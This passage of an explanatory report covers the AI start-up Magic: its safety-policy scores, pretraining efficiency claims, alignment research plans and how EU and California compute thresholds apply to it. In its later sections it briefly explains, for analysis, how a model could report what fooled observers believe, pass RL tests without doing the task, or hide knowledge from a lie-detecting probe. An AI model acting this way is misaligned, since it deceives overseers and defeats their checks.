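| Analysing and evaluating risks | 14% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Treating risks | 8% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
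| Governance | 10% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 11% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

They gave Magic particular credit for involving outside experts in designing its tests and changing its benchmarks, and it was one of only four companies to score above 10 percent for putting numbers on its danger thresholds. But they found no internal audit, nobody with the job of challenging management about risk, and little to encourage employees to speak up. Magic didn't explain how it had chosen its list of risks or why it had left others out, and it made no commitment to share information with governments or other developers. Although Magic wanted to be great at cybersecurity, it scored 6 percent for its measures against theft, while Amazon, the leader, scored 74.

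All twelve policies scored badly, partly because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop safety rules. A company that combined the best parts of all twelve would still score only 51 percent. Magic chose the nuclear comparison itself, which makes the standard less unfair than it might seem for a start-up.

Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that the scores have limits. They graded what each company had written down, so a careful company with a short policy could score worse than a careless one with a long policy. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and some of the scoring relied on judgement.

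Magic could also fairly reply that a company with 23 people and no released model doesn't need an audit department or a risk committee. Its models were far behind the frontier, so it made sense to promise detailed tests later instead of inventing them for abilities the models didn't have. METR notes that other companies without frontier models have taken the same approach. Magic did publish a policy, while Stelling and colleagues name six companies, among them Mistral and Inflection, that promised one at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit and hadn't delivered it.

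This is a good answer to much of the criticism about governance, but even a company that small can easily write down how an employee should report a safety concern, or which government office it would call in an emergency. Having no released model is also less reassuring for Magic than it would be for most companies, because Steinberger wanted to use the model inside the company to do AI research, before or alongside any release. A model that replaces the researchers could be dangerous even if it had no customers. Magic's policy was vaguest about this internal use, where its only provision was that automated monitoring "may also apply for internal usage".

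## 2025 and 2026: near silence, then a research report

Steinberger seems to have stopped giving interviews after the Sequoia episode of September 2024. He has no known podcast appearances or conference talks from 2025 or 2026, and no known forecast newer than the one he gave Huang. He may have written about AGI on X in those years, but this is unconfirmed.

Magic also published little. Its job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, RL Research & Environments*, which dates from about November 2024 and was still online in June 2026, gives the company's mission as building "safe AGI". According to the advertisement, the best way to do this is to automate research and coding, and so "solve alignment more reliably than humans can alone". Steinberger had described the same plan to Huang, but he had said that a million copies of a good researcher might solve alignment mainly because there would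 be so many of them. The advertisement adds the claim that the work would be more reliable too. A critic of the plan would doubt this claim, and the advertisement gives no reason for it.

### How outsiders read the silence

In January 2026 a contributor to Hugging Face, a website where people share models and code, published *Reverse Engineering a $500M Mystery*. The mystery was that Magic had raised half a billion dollars and announced a remarkable model, then released no product or paper.

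The author wanted to know how Magic's model could follow chains of random strings through a very long input. An ordinary language model splits a random 16-letter string into about seven tokens, so looking it up requires matching groups of tokens. The author's program instead treats each string as a single token and gives each token a random list of 128 numbers. Two random lists of that length almost never resemble each other, so the program almost always finds the right string. It is about 300 lines long and scored 100 percent on inputs of up to 10 million tokens, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash fell to 4 percent at 1 million.

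The author then built a small model that finds functions in code in a similar way, attached it to a free coding model, and produced versions of both of Magic's 2024 demonstrations. It did worse on a larger collection of 20,000 functions, where it found the right one only 70 percent of the time, even when the request gave the function's exact name.

The author admits that Magic's real method may be quite different. But if a short program that can't write code gets a perfect score, a high score on Magic's test is weak evidence that a model can program. One reader pointed out that an ordinary text search would probably do as well. The author agreed, and suggested that Magic had gone quiet partly because long context had become less important. A model that can reason and use tools can search a large program and open the files it needs, so it doesn't have to hold the whole program in its context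 window.

### Magic's explanation

Magic gave a different account on 8 September 2026 in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, which is signed "Magic Team", so the words are the company's and not Steinberger's. In late 2024, Magic had trained a small model designed for very long inputs, but its attempts to train bigger ones "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways". It went back to fixing bugs and making training stable.

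Magic's own measurements suggest that its pretraining work went badly at first. Between late 2024 and early 2026, the company made its pretraining only 1.9 times as efficient. It then improved efficiency by a further factor of 11 by July and another factor of 24 by September, or about 500 times in all. Some of this was catching up, because the open models Magic compares itself with were already about 6 to 24 times as efficient as its 2024 version by the same measure. Magic would have had little to announce during a year of struggling to train its models, which explains the silence at least as well as the idea that long context had stopped mattering. The company calls its long-context work "quite mature" and still plans to use it.

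### Matching DeepSeek for half a million dollars

Magic's main result is that it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model that anyone can download, with about one-fiftieth of the computing power. Magic says its run cost about $0.5 million. The comparison is between models at the same stage, as both had been through pretraining but no further training.

The measure is bits per byte, and lower is better. At each point in a text, a model gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the correct token a probability p, its "surprise" is −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 3 bits for one eighth. The score is the total surprise over the whole text divided by the number of bytes (in code, usually one per character), so that models that split text into tokens differently can be compared.

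On private code, some of it Magic's own and some acquired from other start-ups, both models scored 0.202, which is equivalent to giving each correct character a probability of about 87 percent.

The compute figures come from a standard approximation. Training takes about six operations per token for every parameter the model uses on that token, so the total is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of those parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For DeepSeek V4 Pro:

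6 × 48.85 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.67 × 10²⁴ operations

Magic's run took 1.58 × 10²³ operations, so the raw ratio is about 61. Magic claims only 48 because it compares DeepSeek's model with a curve, not with that single run. It trained its current recipe at several sizes, fitted a curve to the scores, and used the curve to estimate how much compute the recipe would need to match DeepSeek's score. A ratio of 48 implies about 2.0 × 10²³ operations, so the actual run did slightly better than the curve predicts. Rounding could hide the difference in score, since a quarter more compute improves the score by only about 0.001 at this size.

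The advantage varies a lot with the kind of text and the model used for comparison. Against DeepSeek V4 Pro, it is 45 times on research papers and 127 times on worked solutions to maths problems, but against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra it is only 15 times on the maths. "More than 10 times" is therefore a safer summary than "50 times". Magic also says that newer models from Moonshot and Meta appear to be 2.5 and 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2, the Moonshot model in its comparison. Magic's 31-fold lead over Kimi K2 on code would therefore shrink to roughly 9 to 12 times against these newer models.

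To make the test fairer, Magic removed test documents that overlapped with its training data, and the company Fireworks checked the rival models' scores on its own software. But Magic chose the test texts itself, and nobody else can repeat the result because Magic hasn't published the recipe or the model. Magic also can't compare its model with those of OpenAI or Anthropic, which keep their base models private.

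Magic then trained a model with ten times as much compute, for about $4 million. It scored 0.194 on private code, better than any open base model in the comparison. The $4 million covers only the final run. Magic's four main models since late 2024 took about five times as much compute in total, and the company also tested tens of smaller changes, training three models for each. Even so, the result supports Steinberger's bet that AGI would cost far less than the largest companies can spend, at least for pretraining.

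### Better prediction and useful work

A model that predicts text well may still be bad at using what it has learned. Nemotron's base model predicts worked maths solutions better than DeepSeek's, but after further training, Nemotron solved 27 percent of a private set of 400 competition problems, while DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 65 percent. Magic suspects that Nvidia's further training was weaker.

Magic gave its own $4 million model a short round of RL, and the model then solved 72 percent of the problems. That is very good for so little training, but GPT-6 Astra solved all of them and Claude 5.1 solved 98 percent.

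The company nevertheless believes that pretraining, RL for agents and the ability to handle long inputs are all it needs to make coding agents better than any person and to automate AI research, though it gives no date. The post has strong evidence for pretraining, but its only evidence for RL comes from short maths problems, which are very different from weeks of research.

Magic's list of unsolved problems includes "exploration and credit assignment in long-horizon RL". Exploration means finding a way to succeed at all, and credit assignment means working out which actions deserve the reward. If an agent takes 10,000 steps to build a program and the program fails, the final result doesn't show which step was the mistake. In 2024 Steinberger called reliability on long tasks "probably the last big problem", and two years later his company was about to scale up its work on it.

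In the same post, Magic wrote that it looked forward "to releasing the thing!", but LLM Reference listed no new Magic model at the start of December.

### Superintelligence and latent knowledge

The post ends with an invitation to help build "aligned superintelligence", where the 2024 job advertisement had said "safe AGI". The new wording probably doesn't reflect a new aim, since Magic was already promising "superhuman AGI" in its press material in 2023. Its undated profile on CapitalG's website describes a hypothetical future in which AI produces 50 years' worth of science and productivity in a month, a 600-fold speed-up.

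The post is more specific about alignment than Steinberger was in the Sequoia interview, though still brief. Magic says it is putting significant work into training methods with "robust theoretical properties". Developers mostly judge alignment training by how the model behaves in tests, whereas a theoretical guarantee could in principle cover untested situations. Magic doesn't say which properties it means or whether it has proved anything.

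It also lists "alignment training against narrowly elicited latent knowledge" as a problem it is working on. Latent knowledge is information a model has learned and uses internally but doesn't necessarily report. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, illustrated the difficulty in 2021 with an AI that guards a diamond. A thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the security camera. The AI's internal calculations may register that the diamond is gone, while a person watching the screen sees nothing wrong.

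The owner could train the AI to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" and reward it whenever its answer matches what people have checked. But the AI could learn either to report what it has worked out about the diamond or to report what a person looking at the screen would believe. Both rules earn the full reward whenever the people are right, and they give different answers only when the people are fooled. Collecting more checked examples doesn't help much if the same people do the checking.

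This is a practical problem when nobody reviews an AI programmer's code. The code may pass every test even though the model's internal calculations contain information about a flaw that the tests miss. If Magic could reliably extract that information, it would have a substitute for the human review that Steinberger wanted to skip.

The post doesn't explain "narrowly elicited". It plausibly means that Magic extracts information from the model about a limited set of questions, perhaps with a small program that reads its internal activity, and then uses the answers to train it. This has a well-known danger. A model rewarded for passing a lie detector may become honest, or it may learn to store the information where the detector can't read it, and both would look like success during training. A method that provably ruled out the second outcome would be a major advance, but Magic hasn't published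 one.

In a footnote, Magic promises an updated AGI Readiness Policy that will cover deployment gates, safety requirements during RL training, and its approach to alignment research. It is unconfirmed whether Magic has published the update. The original was due for revision. METR's comparison lists version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy and version 2.2 of Anthropic's, but Magic's has no version number.

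The three topics are well chosen. During RL, a model might learn to pass the tests without doing the task, so it makes sense to set requirements then and not only at the end. Deployment gates, or conditions a model must meet before release, will be harder to design because Magic wants its agents to "keep learning after deployment through long-context". Such an agent could behave differently after a month of work than it did in the tests, even if its weights never change, so Magic would have to keep testing it after release.

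### What the law would leave to Magic

Magic's own promises matter more because its models were trained with too little computation to fall under the strictest AI laws. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Pretraining run | Operations | Share of EU threshold | Share of California threshold |
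|---|---|---|---|
| Magic's $0.5 million run | 1.58 × 10²³ | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| Magic's $4 million run | 1.63 × 10²⁴ | 16% | 1.6% |
| Magic's largest reported run (early 2026) | 3.85 × 10²⁴ | 39% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.67 × 10²⁴ | 97% | 9.7% |

These figures leave out some operations and all later training, so DeepSeek's true total may be over the EU threshold. But Magic's largest run would stay under it even if its true total were twice as high.

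A company whose model is above the EU threshold must test it for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. A company that puts a smaller general-purpose model on the European market still has to write technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk if it is capable enough.

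SB 53 requires developers above its threshold to publish a report when they release a model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. Developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. None of these duties would apply to the models in Magic's post. Another California law, AB 2013, would require Magic to publish information about its training data once it offered a model to the public.

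Compute thresholds assume that a model's abilities roughly track the compute used to train it, and Magic's result shows how this assumption can fail. Magic estimates that matching its $4 million model with DeepSeek's recipe would cost more than $100 million. At the price Magic paid for compute, that would buy at least 4 × 10²⁵ operations, four times the EU threshold. Magic's own model used less than a sixth of the threshold. The estimate extrapolates beyond the available data, but even a much smaller efficiency gain would let some capable models fall below the threshold.

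Magic could still cross the EU threshold soon. It says it won't stop scaling, and another tenfold increase in compute would bring it to about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations and cost around $40 million. Reaching California's threshold would cost about $250 million at the same cost per operation.

The larger gap is internal use. Most of the EU's duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and SB 53's reports on internal use apply only to the richest developers. Neither law would therefore require Magic to test a model of its present size for dangerous abilities before using it to automate its own AI research, which is the company's main goal. Whether Magic ran such tests, limited what the model can access, protected it against theft or decided to pause would depend almost entirely on its own policy. Such policies are hard to enforce, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*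 (2025) finds developers' commitments so vague that it is hard to tell whether they have kept them.
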